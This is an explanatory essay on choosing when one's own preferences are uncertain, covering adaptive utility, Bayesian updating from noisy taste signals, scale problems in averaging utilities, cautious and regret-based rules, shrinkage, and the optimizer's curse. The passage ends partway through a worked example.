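# Learning human values from noisy feedback when preferences are uncertain

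## Being unsure what you prefer, and learning from noisy signals

Decision theory studies how a person should choose, given what she believes and what she wants. In the standard version, she can be unsure about almost anything in the world around her, such as tomorrow's weather, but not about what she wants. The theory assumes she knows her preferences in full, even for things she has never tried.

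Real people often have to choose before they know what they like. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, asks why anyone would test-drive a car, or why companies would hand out free samples, if people already knew how much they liked the product. Trying things helps, but the evidence is noisy, since a meal may be bad because of the dish or because the cook had a bad day. A friend, shop or machine trying to serve someone well faces the same difficulty, and has to infer what that person likes from only their words and choices.

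### What a utility function is

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the *decision maker*, the person who chooses and whose utility is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains where the numbers come from using the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She can choose between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If she is indifferent when the lottery's chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Bangkok is therefore 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if they are 1 and 5. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but the relative sizes of the gaps reflect her preferences.

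The size of the gaps between utilities matters when outcomes are uncertain. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities it might bring, each weighted by its probability, and the standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. A ranking of outcomes isn't enough to identify that option. For example, an even chance of utility 2 or 4 averages 3, which beats an even chance of 0 or 5, which averages 2.5. If the 5 were a 10 instead, the four outcomes would be ranked in the same order, but the second gamble would be better, with an average of 5.

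### Simon's cheese

All this assumes the decision maker can answer the question about Bangkok, and a woman who has never been there may not be able to. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, a memorandum on how creatures with limited powers of calculation might choose, Simon (1953) wrote of such a creature that "it doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese." He kept the sentence in the 1955 journal version, along with the consequence he drew from it, that part of what you get from choosing an option is information about the payoff function itself. He did not try to include this in the formal model. He also introduced the cheese as a case where experience may *change* the payoff function, which blurs the difference between finding out that you like cheese and coming to like it.

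In the 1970s, the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot developed a formal model of uncertain preferences. They objected that the usual theory lets a decision maker revise her probabilities when she learns something, but not her utilities, and they repeated this objection in *Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987). They proposed treating the unknown part of the utility function like any other unknown quantity, by assigning probabilities to it and updating them with experience. *Adaptive utility* is the average of the possible utility functions under the decision maker's current beliefs, so it shifts as she learns.

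The pair also hoped to explain the Allais paradox, a set of gambles among which many people choose in a way that no fixed utility function can match. Houlding, who built his thesis on their work, rejects this explanation. It would require people to learn about their own tastes merely from hearing the gambles offered, which seems implausible. The pair's core idea does not depend on explaining the paradox. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, has since given axioms for an agent who learns an object's utility by consuming it. The problem is harder when the agent is still unsure of the utility after consuming the object.

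### The unknown parameter, and what it leaves out

The *preference parameter* θ is the unknown quantity that determines which of several possible utility functions is truly the decision maker's. Houlding calls it her "state of mind". *Preference uncertainty* is uncertainty about θ, and it is easy to confuse with two other things.

Uncertainty about what an action will bring about is different from uncertainty about what one prefers. In Houlding's example, one shop sells only chocolate cake, and another sells carrot cake on some days and sponge on others. A customer may be unsure which cake the second shop has today, which is a fact about the world, and how much she would enjoy carrot compared with sponge, which is a fact about her and is represented by θ. Her tastes can't change which cake is on the counter, but they can be evidence about it. If the owner is good at guessing what his customers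 want, a customer who thinks she probably prefers carrot has some reason to expect carrot.

In practice, uncertainty about preferences can be hard to separate from uncertainty about the options. A buyer on a test drive learns both how the car handles and how much she cares about handling, so the example doesn't quite isolate preference uncertainty. Houlding raises the same point about Erdem and Keane's study of American detergent buyers, who were unsure how well each brand cleaned. Those shoppers would have no doubts left if they knew every attribute of every brand, but a decision maker who is unsure of θ could know all this and still be unsure which brand she prefers.

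Preferences can also change. Houlding assumes that a person's true preferences are fixed and not chosen, and that only her beliefs about them change. But a child who hates olives and grows into an adult who loves them may have changed, in which case tasting more olives at age ten would not have revealed the later liking. Cyert and DeGroot counted fads as evidence for their theory, while Houlding thinks most fads are changes in what people actually like, which is the more natural reading. *Value uncertainty*, an online essay, similarly distinguishes doubt about what a person values now from doubt about what she will value later. It adds a third case, in which a person holds two values that really do conflict and has no hidden answer to uncover. All of these can look the same to an observer who sees only that she took the apple on Monday and the banana on Tuesday.

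### An apple, a banana and one update

Houlding gives the example of a woman buying fruit at lunch. She has eaten apples many times but never a banana. She can look at the banana, smell it and ask her friends about it.

Put some numbers on her. An apple is always worth 1 to her. A banana is worth 1.5 if she turns out to be someone who likes bananas and 0.5 if she does not, so θ has two possible values. Before any taste she gives the first a probability of 0.4. That is her *prior*. On average, then, the banana is worth

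0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9

This average makes sense only because both possible utility functions use the same scale, with the apple at 1 on each. If she is buying fruit only once, she should take the apple.

Now she gets a bite of banana. A bite is a *noisy signal*: what she notices depends on her true utility, but it can err. The banana might be under-ripe or over-ripe, and she has no experience that would let her tell a poor banana from a poor match. Houlding observes that with evidence of this sort she will "never be certain of her true preferences". Suppose the signal is right 70% of the time. If she is a banana-liker, she comes away with "liked it" with probability 0.7; if she is not, she does so with probability 0.3. These two figures are the *likelihood* of the signal, meaning how probable it is under each value of θ. Bayes' rule combines them with the prior to give the *posterior*,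 her belief after the signal:

P(θ | signal) = P(signal | θ) × P(θ) / P(signal)

With a "liked it" the sum is

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28 / 0.46 ≈ 0.61

The probability that she likes bananas has risen from 0.4 to 0.61, and the expected value of a banana from 0.9 to 1.11, so she should now prefer the banana. If the bite had gone badly, the same rule would have lowered the probability to 0.22 and the expected value to 0.72.

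Repeated signals are easier to follow as odds. Her starting odds of liking bananas are 2 to 3. Each "liked it" multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each "didn't like it" divides them by 7/3, so one of each puts her back where she began. Three "liked it" signals in a row bring the odds to about 8.5 to 1, which raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.89. Among people with her prior who get three such signals in a row, about one in ten does not like bananas. Ten in a row would still leave a chance of roughly one in 3,000 that she does not like them, and no finite number would reduce that chance to zero.

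A signal can be cruder than a judgment of the fruit. Houlding describes a suggestion by Cyert and DeGroot in which the decision maker notices only whether an experience was better or worse than she expected. She can still learn from this if she can assign a probability to each of those two results under each value of θ.

### Why the uncertainty lasts

One could take the arithmetic as reassuring. The doubt never quite vanishes, but it shrinks fast, and somebody who eats lunch every day will have plenty of bananas. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, took roughly this view, and expected a consumer usually to pin down her utility function with high precision. Four things get in the way:

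1. *Few trials.* Nobody buys enough houses or starts enough careers for the errors to average out.
2. *Trials that stop too early.* After one bad bite she expects 0.72 from the next banana, and she may go back to apples for good whether or not bananas suit her.
3. *Errors shared by all signals.* If every banana she tries comes from the same under-ripe bunch, the tenth bite repeats the mistake of the first.
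4. *Data that fit several utility functions equally well.* A woman who knows her tastes and never errs will take the banana every time if it is worth 1.1 to her and every time if it is worth 1.5, so a thousand such choices cannot separate the two.

The second has experimental support. In *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019), 646 people shopped online for invented fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. They could always buy "bread", which they knew was worth 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed true worth between 50 and 80 points, but shoppers began with only a guess at it, which could be off by as much as 25 points in some groups and 49 in others. Buying one unit of a fruit revealed its true worth, yet people still left some fruits untried. They sampled less as the rounds went by, and the earnings they lost through ignorance fell and then levelled off above zero.

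The remaining errors tended to be underestimates, because a shopper who overrates a fruit buys it and discovers her mistake, while one who underrates it leaves it on the shelf and doesn't find out. The experimenters assigned the fruits' values, so the result is about people's willingness to explore, not their actual tastes. But real tasting is noisier and often costs more than a click, so it would be surprising if people explored more thoroughly outside the experiment. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) reach a matching theoretical conclusion in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*: choices eventually settle, but not necessarily at the person's true preferences. Someone who has ordered the same lunch for ten years may have stopped trying alternatives before she found her favourite.

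The fourth obstacle can arise without an outside observer, when a person learns her own tastes from experience. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer with fixed but unknown tastes who consumes goods in bundles. She feels the total utility of each bundle plus some random noise, and infers what each good contributes, much as a statistician would with a regression. Suppose she always eats bananas with yoghurt, and overrates bananas by 0.2 while underrating yoghurt by 0.2. The errors cancel, so each bowl tastes on average as good as she expected, and nothing prompts her to revise her estimates however many bowls she eats. She would learn more from eating one banana on its own, and in the model consumers learn most by tasting goods singly. A seller who knew her errors could keep choosing bundles that leave them uncorrected.

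### Two kinds of learner

So far the learner and the decision maker have been the same person. In the other setting, an observer tries to learn θ from the decision maker's feedback (her ratings, comparisons and choices). This is called *value learning* when the observer is a machine that will act on what it infers.

Bayes' rule applies to both problems. If she tells a friend "liked it" after her first bite, and the friend starts from the same 0.4 and trusts the report to be right 70% of the time, the friend also arrives at 0.61. But they need different likelihoods. Hers has to describe how true utility produces an experience, while the friend's has to describe how it produces what she says or does, which also depends on her beliefs about herself. Suppose the friend sees her buy an apple before she has ever tasted a banana. A friend who assumes that she knows her own tastes will conclude that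 she dislikes bananas. She bought the apple because she expected a utility of 1 from it and only 0.9 from a banana. She would have done so whichever kind of person she is, so the purchase is evidence about her beliefs but not about θ.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer trying to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning them. In one of their examples, a film service has a user who samples several genres before she settles on thrillers. The service sees what she watches but not how much she enjoys it. They take it as established that behaviour alone cannot reveal her exact utility function, so they also consider weaker goals, such as learning which option is best for her. The observer can learn this if her mistakes become rare enough over time. But without stronger assumptions about how she learns,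 no method for estimating *how much* better the best option is can guarantee that its errors will shrink to zero.

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that AI shopping assistants typically assume users already know what they want. They had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked each of them about ten features, such as neckline and material. For each feature, participants could answer immediately, ask to see examples, or ask for an explanation. All 25 asked for help on at least one feature, which shows that even when choosing a sweater, people sometimes have no answer ready when asked directly what they prefer. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The study is small, and it counted any written answer as a preference, so it cannot show whether the answers matched what people would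 have enjoyed wearing.

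## Choosing when several utility functions might be yours

A shopper who is unsure which neckline she likes can try on a few sweaters, but she eventually has to choose one while still somewhat unsure. The main answer in decision theory is to choose the option with the highest adaptive utility, which is the option's average utility across the utility functions that might be hers.

### Averaging over tastes

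The calculation has two layers. For each possible value of θ, she finds an option's expected utility in the ordinary way. Then she averages those figures over θ, according to how likely she thinks each value is:

U(d) = Σ_θ P(θ) × Σ_r P(r | d) × u(r | θ)

Here d is the option, r is an outcome it might bring, and u(r | θ) is how good that outcome is for her if θ is her true preference parameter. U(d) is the option's adaptive utility. *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (Boutilier, 2003) calls the same quantity "expected expected utility" because it is an expectation of expected utilities. The banana's 0.9 is the simplest case, where the outcome is certain and only the taste is uncertain.

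The formula is correct only if her tastes are independent of the state of the world. In the cake shop example, suppose chocolate cake is always worth 0.6 to her. Her favourite of carrot and sponge is worth 1 and the other 0, and she thinks each is equally likely to be her favourite. If the owner of the second shop tosses a coin to decide which to bake, a visit there is worth 0.5, and she should buy the chocolate. If he guesses his customers' tastes correctly 80% of the time, a visit is worth 0.8. In both cases, carrot has an even chance of being baked and an even chance of being her favourite. The cases differ only in how often the shop bakes her favourite, so she has to average over combinations of taste and cake.

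### The argument from the axioms

Averaging is not the only conceivable rule. She could simply act on her most likely taste, for instance. Houlding argues for averaging from six standard axioms, which are conditions on a rational person's preferences among options, including lotteries:

1. *Completeness.* Given any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity.* If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
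3. *Continuity.* If she prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is better than B, and some other lottery between them is worse.
4. *Independence.* If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a lottery between A and C to a lottery that has B in A's place at the same odds.
5. *Monotonicity.* If two bets on a horse race differ only in what they pay when one particular horse wins, she prefers the bet with the better prize for that horse.
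6. *Reversal.* If her prize depends on both a horse race and a roulette wheel, she doesn't care which of them runs first.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences meet conditions like the first four, she ranks lotteries by expected utility, and her utility function is unique apart from its zero and unit. Their lotteries had known odds, like those of a roulette wheel. Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann added the last two conditions to cover events such as horse races, where she must supply the probabilities herself.

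Houlding applies this result twice. The first application assumes that the woman at the fruit counter knows her taste, and the axioms give her a utility function u(· | θ) for each taste θ she might have. The second treats the utilities from these functions as prizes, so a banana becomes a lottery that pays 1.5 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6. If her preferences among such lotteries also meet the axioms, some utility function over the prizes ranks the lotteries by its expected value.

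Suppose the possible utility functions are *commensurable*, meaning that a utility of 1.5 stands for the same amount of good in each of them. Then the function over prizes can leave every number unchanged, so that a prize of 1.5 has a utility of 1.5. The expected value of this function is the average of the possible utilities. The theorem allows only one such function, apart from the choice of zero and unit, so someone who meets all the conditions must rank options by that average.

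Houlding checks whether any axiom becomes less plausible when the prizes are utilities. The main concern is monotonicity, which requires a prize to be worth the same whatever happens. A banana's worth depends on θ, so it doesn't meet this requirement. A utility does if the scales are commensurable, because it already includes the effect of taste.

Combining the utility functions therefore requires their scales to be commensurable, which Houlding defines with gambles. Given three pairs of an outcome and a taste, with utilities u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ u₃ that are not all equal, the scales are commensurable if the decision maker would be indifferent between having the middle pair for certain and a gamble that gives her the best pair with probability (u₂ − u₃)/(u₁ − u₃) and the worst pair otherwise. (The thesis prints u₂/u₁, which is right when u₃ is zero.) Completeness is now a much stronger requirement than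 when she knew her tastes, because she has to be able to rank "a banana, if I am someone who likes them" against "an apple, if I am someone who doesn't". If she has no preferences of that kind, the axioms still give her a utility function for each taste, but no way to combine them.

### Why a single choice looks ordinary

A second customer has eaten hundreds of bananas and knows that one is worth exactly 0.9 to her. She and the doubtful woman both buy the apple. They would also rank all lotteries over apples, bananas and going without lunch the same way, if going without is worth 0 to both of them whatever their tastes. An onlooker could not use their choices to tell them apart, as long as neither woman learns anything between choices. Houlding accepts this, and describes adaptive utility as "of little benefit" for a single decision.

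The two women respond differently to evidence. The doubtful woman changes her mind about bananas after a bad bite, and she might pay for a bite before choosing, while her neighbour has nothing to learn from one.

### The scale problem

With one utility function, the arbitrary zero and unit do no harm. With several, the choice of units can reverse the advice. Houlding shows this with four numbers, which are easier to follow with a story attached. A woman is choosing between a week in a quiet cottage (d₁) and a week at a music festival (d₂), and she has never spent that long in a crowd. If she turns out to love crowds (θ₁), the cottage is worth 2 and the festival 4. If she turns out to hate them (θ₂), the cottage is worth 1 and the festival 0. She thinks the two are equally likely, so the averages are

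cottage: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

festival: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2

and she should book the festival. Now triple the numbers under θ₂, making the cottage worth 3 and leaving the festival at 0. A crowd-hater with these numbers has exactly the preferences she had before, down to the lotteries she would accept. But the averages are now 2.5 for the cottage and 2 for the festival, so she should book the cottage.

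Adding a constant to both θ₂ numbers would not have changed the advice, because it raises both averages equally. Multiplying them by k can change it, because the cottage then averages (2 + k)/2 while the festival stays at 2, so the advice switches when k passes 2. A multiplier has the same effect on her choice as a change in her beliefs. Tripling the θ₂ numbers at even odds leads to the same booking as leaving them alone and making θ₂ three times as likely as θ₁. Nobody could tell from the booking alone whether she thinks she *probably* hates crowds or thinks she might hate them *a lot*.

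Boutilier pointed out this sensitivity five years before Houlding. The fruit example avoided it by assumption. A utility scale needs two fixed points. The example set the apple at 1 for both tastes, and going without lunch, at 0 for both, can serve as the second point.

### Shared best and worst outcomes

Boutilier's fix generalises this trick. He assumes *extremum equivalence*, which means that all the possible utility functions have the same best outcome and the same worst outcome, and all assign the same value to the best (such as 1) and the same value to the worst (such as 0).

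Once both utility functions assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, every utility in between is equivalent to a probability of getting the best outcome rather than the worst. Suppose that with one taste she would value an option the same as a 0.8 chance of the best outcome, and with the other taste the same as a 0.3 chance. If the two tastes are equally likely, the option's average utility is 0.55, so it is as good as a lottery with a 0.55 chance of the best outcome and a 0.45 chance of the worst.

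The holiday needs two such anchors. Let the best outcome be a month of travel with all expenses paid, and the worst a week in hospital. Say these are worth 10 and 0 if she loves crowds, and 3 and −1 if she hates them, in the units of the original example. Stretching both scales to run from 0 to 1 gives:

| | Loves crowds | Hates crowds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottage | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
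| Festival | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.325 |

The cottage wins narrowly. Tripling the crowd-hater's utilities no longer affects the choice, because it also triples the gap between hospital and travel, so the rescaling cancels it out.

Houlding objects that many real problems have no shared best and worst. One taste may put apples on top and the other bananas, and she is often unsure about exactly this kind of reversal. Adding outside outcomes, such as the hospital, can solve that problem. He also objects that *how strongly* she cares may be part of the doubt. Extremum equivalence rules this out from the start, and adding outside outcomes doesn't help. Suppose that if she hates crowds she is also a placid person, to whom everything matters half as much. The crowd-hater's gap between cottage and festival should then be 0.125 instead of 0.25, which is less than the crowd-lover's gap of 0.2, so the festival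 wins.

*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) raises the same difficulty for averaging different people's ratings of machine-written text. A shared rating scale doesn't solve this, because the same step on the scale can mean more to one person than to another.

### Gambles over tastes

Houlding's own repair does not need shared extremes. The decision maker finds the best and worst pairs of outcome and taste and assigns them utilities of 1 and 0. For each taste, she then places its best and worst outcomes on that scale by asking which gamble between the two extreme pairs would be just as good as each one. These two answers fix the zero and unit of that taste's utility function.

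His example is a patient choosing a treatment. Each treatment has a score t for speed of recovery and a score s for mildness of side-effects, both from 0 to 1, with higher being better. The patient has never been seriously ill. She may be someone who cares only about speed, with utility t, or someone who cares equally about both, with utility 0.5s + 0.5t. She decides that the best pair is a perfect treatment if she cares only about speed, and that the worst pair is the worst treatment if she cares only about speed. If she cares about both, she puts the perfect treatment at 0.7 and the worst at 0.2. The rescaled function for caring about both is therefore

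0.5 × (0.5s + 0.5t) + 0.2

(The thesis gives 0.4 and 0.3 in place of 0.5 and 0.2, a slip, since the worst treatment would then come out at 0.3.)

The rescaling can change which treatment she should pick. Suppose treatment A is fast but harsh (t = 0.8, s = 0.1), treatment B is slower but mild (t = 0.6, s = 0.9), and the two tastes are equally likely. The original formulas favour B, by 0.675 to 0.625. After rescaling, A scores higher, at about 0.61 to 0.59. Mild side-effects now count for less, because her answers imply that less is at stake for her if she cares about both speed and side-effects.

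The problem is that nobody can play these gambles. She can't enter a lottery whose prize is being a different kind of patient. Houlding replies that ordinary utility theory also relies on hypothetical choices. It does, but a travel agent could really offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and her choice would show whether someone had described her preferences correctly. No event could test a description of her preferences between gambles over tastes.

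He also concedes that if she worked out *every* utility this way, she would have to know her preferences in full again, and over a longer list of things than before, which defeats much of the purpose. His shortcut needs only the endpoints, but she must already know the shape of each possible utility function.

### The same problem in moral uncertainty

The scale problem also arises in philosophy, when people must act under uncertainty between moral theories. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of a lottery winner who wants to do the right thing with her money. Under an impartial theory, to which she gives a probability of 0.4, donating to an effective malaria charity is worth 1,000 and helping her family is worth 10. Under a family-centred theory, with probability 0.6, the values are 40 and 60. Donating has the higher expected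 value, 424 to 40. Dividing the impartial theory's numbers by 100 doesn't change its ranking or relative gaps, but helping her family then has the higher expected value, about 36 to 28.

Makins proposes that the winner use the strengths of her own desires instead of the theories' numbers. For each theory, she should ask how much *she* would want each option if that theory were true, then average those strengths of desire. All the numbers then measure her own desires, so there are no separate scales to reconcile. For uncertain tastes, this is much the same as Houlding's comparison of outcome-and-taste pairs, and it faces the same objection.

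Makins quotes the philosopher Richard Bradley, who holds that a supposition is a standpoint from which a person evaluates things, not part of what she evaluates. She can compare a cottage with a festival supposing she hates crowds, but on his view it makes no sense to compare a cottage supposing she hates crowds with a festival supposing she loves them. Makins answers that people easily compare *beliefs* across suppositions. For example, they can ask whether rain in London, given rain in Leeds, is more likely than tuberculosis, given a positive test.

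The analogy helps less than it seems to, because probabilities run from impossible to certain under every supposition, which gives them two shared points that utilities lack. Still, people do make rough versions of the disputed comparisons. Someone may be fairly sure that hating the festival would be worse for her than finding the cottage a little dull, even without knowing which will happen. Such comparisons seem meaningful, even if a figure such as 0.7 is more precise than her judgment.

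### Rules that do not average

If no common scale is available, a different rule might work without one. The table shows what five rules recommend for the holiday, first with the original numbers and then after two changes to the θ₂ numbers. Neither change alters any preference she would have as a crowd-hater.

| Rule | Original | θ₂ tripled | 10 added to θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, at even odds | festival | cottage | festival |
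| Worst case | cottage | cottage | festival |
| Minimax regret | festival | cottage | festival |
| Cautious utility, in money | cottage | cottage | cottage |
| Unanimity | unranked | unranked | unranked |

The *worst-case* rule scores each option by its lowest expected utility across the possible tastes. According to Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), Fabio Maccheroni studied a model of this kind in 2002, based on the idea that the most pessimistic of a person's selves makes the decision. The cottage's lowest score is 1 and the festival's is 0, so she books the cottage. Multiplying the θ₂ scores by any positive number doesn't change her choice, because the festival's lowest score stays at 0, but shifting their zero can. If 10 is added to each θ₂ score, the lowest scores become 2 for the cottage and 4 for the festival, both from θ₁, and she books the festival. The rule therefore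 needs a shared zero as well as a shared unit.

Under *minimax regret*, she picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret under a taste is how much utility she would lose by choosing it instead of the best option for that taste. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, adopt the rule for automated decision aids that have to advise a user without knowing her full utility function. The cottage's largest regret is 2, if she loves crowds, and the festival's is 1, if she hates them, so she books the festival. Tripling the θ₂ numbers raises the festival's largest regret to 3, so she books the cottage instead.

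With two options and two possible tastes that rank them differently, minimax regret always makes the same choice as averaging at even odds, which is why their rows in the table are identical. But minimax regret doesn't depend on how likely she thinks each taste is. If she were 90% sure that she loves crowds, averaging would favour the festival before and after the tripling, while minimax regret would still switch.

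### Caution, with money as the yardstick

In *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva set out a rule that compares sums of money instead of utilities. The *certainty equivalent* of an option under a utility function v is the sure amount of money that is exactly as good as the option according to v. A cautious person works out this amount for every utility function she considers possible and values the option at the lowest:

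V(p) = inf_v c(p, v), where c(p, v) = v⁻¹(E_p[v])

Here p is the option, E_p[v] is its expected utility under v, and v⁻¹ converts that utility back into money. If someone thinks an even chance of $10,000 or nothing is worth between $3,500 and $4,500 to her, she will pay at most $3,500 for it.

Converting utilities back into money removes the effect of any rescaling, because changing the zero point or unit alters the utility of the option and of money together. If £100 is worth one unit more than nothing under both tastes on the original numbers, the cottage is worth £200 or £100 to her, and the festival £400 or £0. The cottage's lowest value is £100 and the festival's is £0, so she books the cottage however the utilities are rescaled.

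The trio designed the rule to explain behaviour. In one of the Allais gambles, most people prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, yet many of them also prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. This combination is inconsistent with expected utility, because the second pair of gambles is just the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter. It is consistent with the cautious rule. A sure 3,000 is worth 3,000 under every utility function, so caution lowers the value of the gambles but not of the sure thing. With one pair of utility functions, the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth about 2,904, less than the sure 3,000, while the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 535 and the 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 530.

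That model covers only lotteries over money. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) extends it to goods of uncertain worth. Suppose someone is unsure whether a mug is worth $1 or $2 to her. She will pay no more than $1 for it, in case that is all it is worth, but once she owns it she won't sell for less than $2, in case it is worth that much. This would explain the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which is usually attributed to losses hurting more than gains please. The effect is weaker for familiar goods and shrinks when people get information about what the good is worth, as one would expect if doubt about its worth were the cause.

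This is decent evidence that people are cautious when they don't know how much they like something, but it doesn't show that they should be. The rule gives a taste that someone thinks very unlikely the same influence as a probable one. If the woman planning her holiday thought there was only a 1% chance that she hates crowds, the rule would still favour the cottage, even though its average would be 1.99 and the festival's 3.96. Houlding mentions an old reply to those who want to add caution to expected utility, which is that utilities already reflect a person's dislike of risk. The reply also applies to uncertain tastes if she set her scale by gambles over tastes, because her answers would reflect any dislike of those gambles.

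Rescaling the utility functions doesn't change the choice because the options are valued in money, and caution has little to do with it. If £100 means the same to her under both tastes, she can also average the values in pounds, and the festival wins by £200 to £150. Using money is itself an assumption, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose the woman with the uncertain mug can have either $3 or two mugs. If she is cautious and measures in money, she values the two mugs at $2, the least they might be worth to her, and takes the $3. If she measures in mugs, the $3 is worth three mugs if a mug is worth $1 to her, but only one and a half if it is worth $2, so caution leads her to take the two mugs. Money is a reasonable unit for someone who is unsure how much she values mugs, but a poor one for someone who is unsure how much money matters to her.

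### Leaving some options unranked

One could also give up completeness. On the *unanimity* rule, she ranks one option above another only if it does at least as well under every utility function that might be hers, and better under at least one. Rescaling the functions can't affect the result, because she only compares numbers within a single utility function. But the rule often leaves options unranked when she still has to choose. For example, the festival is better if she loves crowds and the cottage is better if she hates them, so she ranks neither above the other. The 2015 paper shows that if she starts from unanimity and settles every doubtful comparison between a lottery and a sure sum in favour of the sure sum, the only complete ranking she can reach is the cautious one.

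Comparing options under both tastes can still rule some out. Suppose she could also choose a campsite, worth 2.5 if she loves crowds and 0.2 if she hates them. Neither the cottage nor the festival beats it under both tastes, but tossing a coin between them does, with an expected value of 3 if she loves crowds and 0.5 if she hates them. So whatever scale she uses, and however likely she thinks each taste is, at least one of the two is better than the campsite, and she can rule it out.

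She may not need an exact scale to decide between the remaining two, either. At even odds the cottage has the higher average whenever k is above 2. If she is confident only that k lies between 2.5 and 4, every scale she considers possible favours the cottage. Houlding makes a similar point about vague probabilities, which don't need to be made precise if one decision is best under all the candidates. In this example k is above 2 exactly when wrongly choosing the festival would be a worse mistake than wrongly choosing the cottage. She can therefore decide by judging which mistake would be worse, without putting a number on either.

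## Correcting noisy signals before choosing

Averaging over tastes requires probabilities, which come largely from experience, and a person usually has better evidence about some options than others. Suppose a woman is deciding where to have lunch. She has eaten at one café sixteen times and rated her enjoyment of those lunches 6 on average. She has eaten at another café once and rated that lunch 7. The first café is probably the better choice, even though the second has the higher score.

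### Shrinking signals towards the average

Here θ is the list of the cafés' true utilities, which are how much she would enjoy lunch at each one on average. Suppose the true utilities of cafés in her town follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m = 5 and standard deviation τ = 1, so about two thirds of them are between 4 and 6. This distribution is her prior for any café she hasn't tried.

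The signal from a single lunch is the café's true utility plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Independent errors partly cancel when she averages lunches, so the error in the average has a standard deviation of 2/√n after n lunches. The noise σ is therefore 0.5 for the familiar café and 2 for the new one.

When the prior and the noise are both normal, Bayes' rule reduces to a short formula for the expected utility of a café after a signal s:

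posterior mean = m + k(s − m), with k = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The number k is the fraction of the signal's distance from the average that she should believe. It is close to 1 when the noise is small compared with the real differences between cafés, and close to 0 when the noise is large. Statisticians call this pull towards the average *shrinkage*. For the two cafés it gives

familiar: k = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so 5 + 0.8 × (6 − 5) = 5.8

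new: k = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so 5 + 0.2 × (7 − 5) = 5.4

She should go to the familiar café, unless she also wants to learn more about the new one. Her first lunch at the new café would have had to score above 9 to make it the better choice. There is still about a one in three chance that the new café is truly better. Shrinkage also raises low scores. If that first lunch had scored 2, she should expect the next one to score 4.4.

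The answer depends on her prior as well as her lunches. If cafés in her town averaged 6, the new one would be the better choice, with an estimated score of 6.2 against 6. It would also be slightly better if τ were 2, because very good cafés would then be more common and a 7 would be less likely to be a fluke.

### When the highest signal is the right choice

She can skip the arithmetic if she has the same prior for every option and all the signals are equally noisy. The formula then shrinks every signal by the same fraction, which leaves their order unchanged.

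This can work even when the noise is not normal. In *Better may be worse*, Mattsson, Voorneveld and Weibull (2004) study people choosing a school, doctor or pension plan from imperfect signals. They show that always choosing the option with the highest signal is optimal if the signals have a version of the *monotone likelihood ratio* property, and that this condition is close to necessary. Roughly, the property means that higher signals are always better news. For any two possible signals, such as 7 and 8, the chance of the higher one divided by the chance of the lower one must never fall as the option's true utility rises.

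Signals can lack this property when she doesn't know how reliable each one is. Suppose she gets tips from strangers online, half of whom report with a noise of 0.5 and half with a noise of 4, and she can't tell which are which. With the same prior as before, a tip of 7 should lead her to expect 5.79, but a tip of 8 only 5.43, because an 8 is so far above the usual range that it probably came from an unreliable stranger. *A normative theory of luck* describes a similar effect in a 2012 model of success by Denrell and Liu. The most successful people in the model tend to come from settings where early luck leads to further success, so exceptional success can be a sign of *less* merit.

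Even when choosing the option with the highest signal is optimal, improving one of the options can leave the chooser worse off. Suppose she is choosing between two doctors worth 10 and 0 to her, and her signal about each has a noise of 1. She almost always picks the better doctor and gets 10. If the worse doctor improves to 9, she will mistake him for the better one about 24% of the time, and her average falls to 9.76. Mattsson and his co-authors prove that this loss can occur even when she can pay for more precise signals and buys the optimal amount of precision.

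### The optimizer's curse

Someone who picks the option with the highest signal tends to be disappointed, even if each signal is right on average. The highest signal is at least as high as the best option's signal, which on average equals that option's true utility. The best option's true utility is in turn at least as high as that of the option she picks. So the highest signal is, on average, at least as high as the true utility of her choice, and usually higher. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

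Suppose ten cafés are all worth exactly 5 to her, and she gets one signal about each with a noise of 1. The best-looking café is the one with the luckiest error. The average size of the largest of ten such errors is

∫ x × 10 × φ(x) × Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

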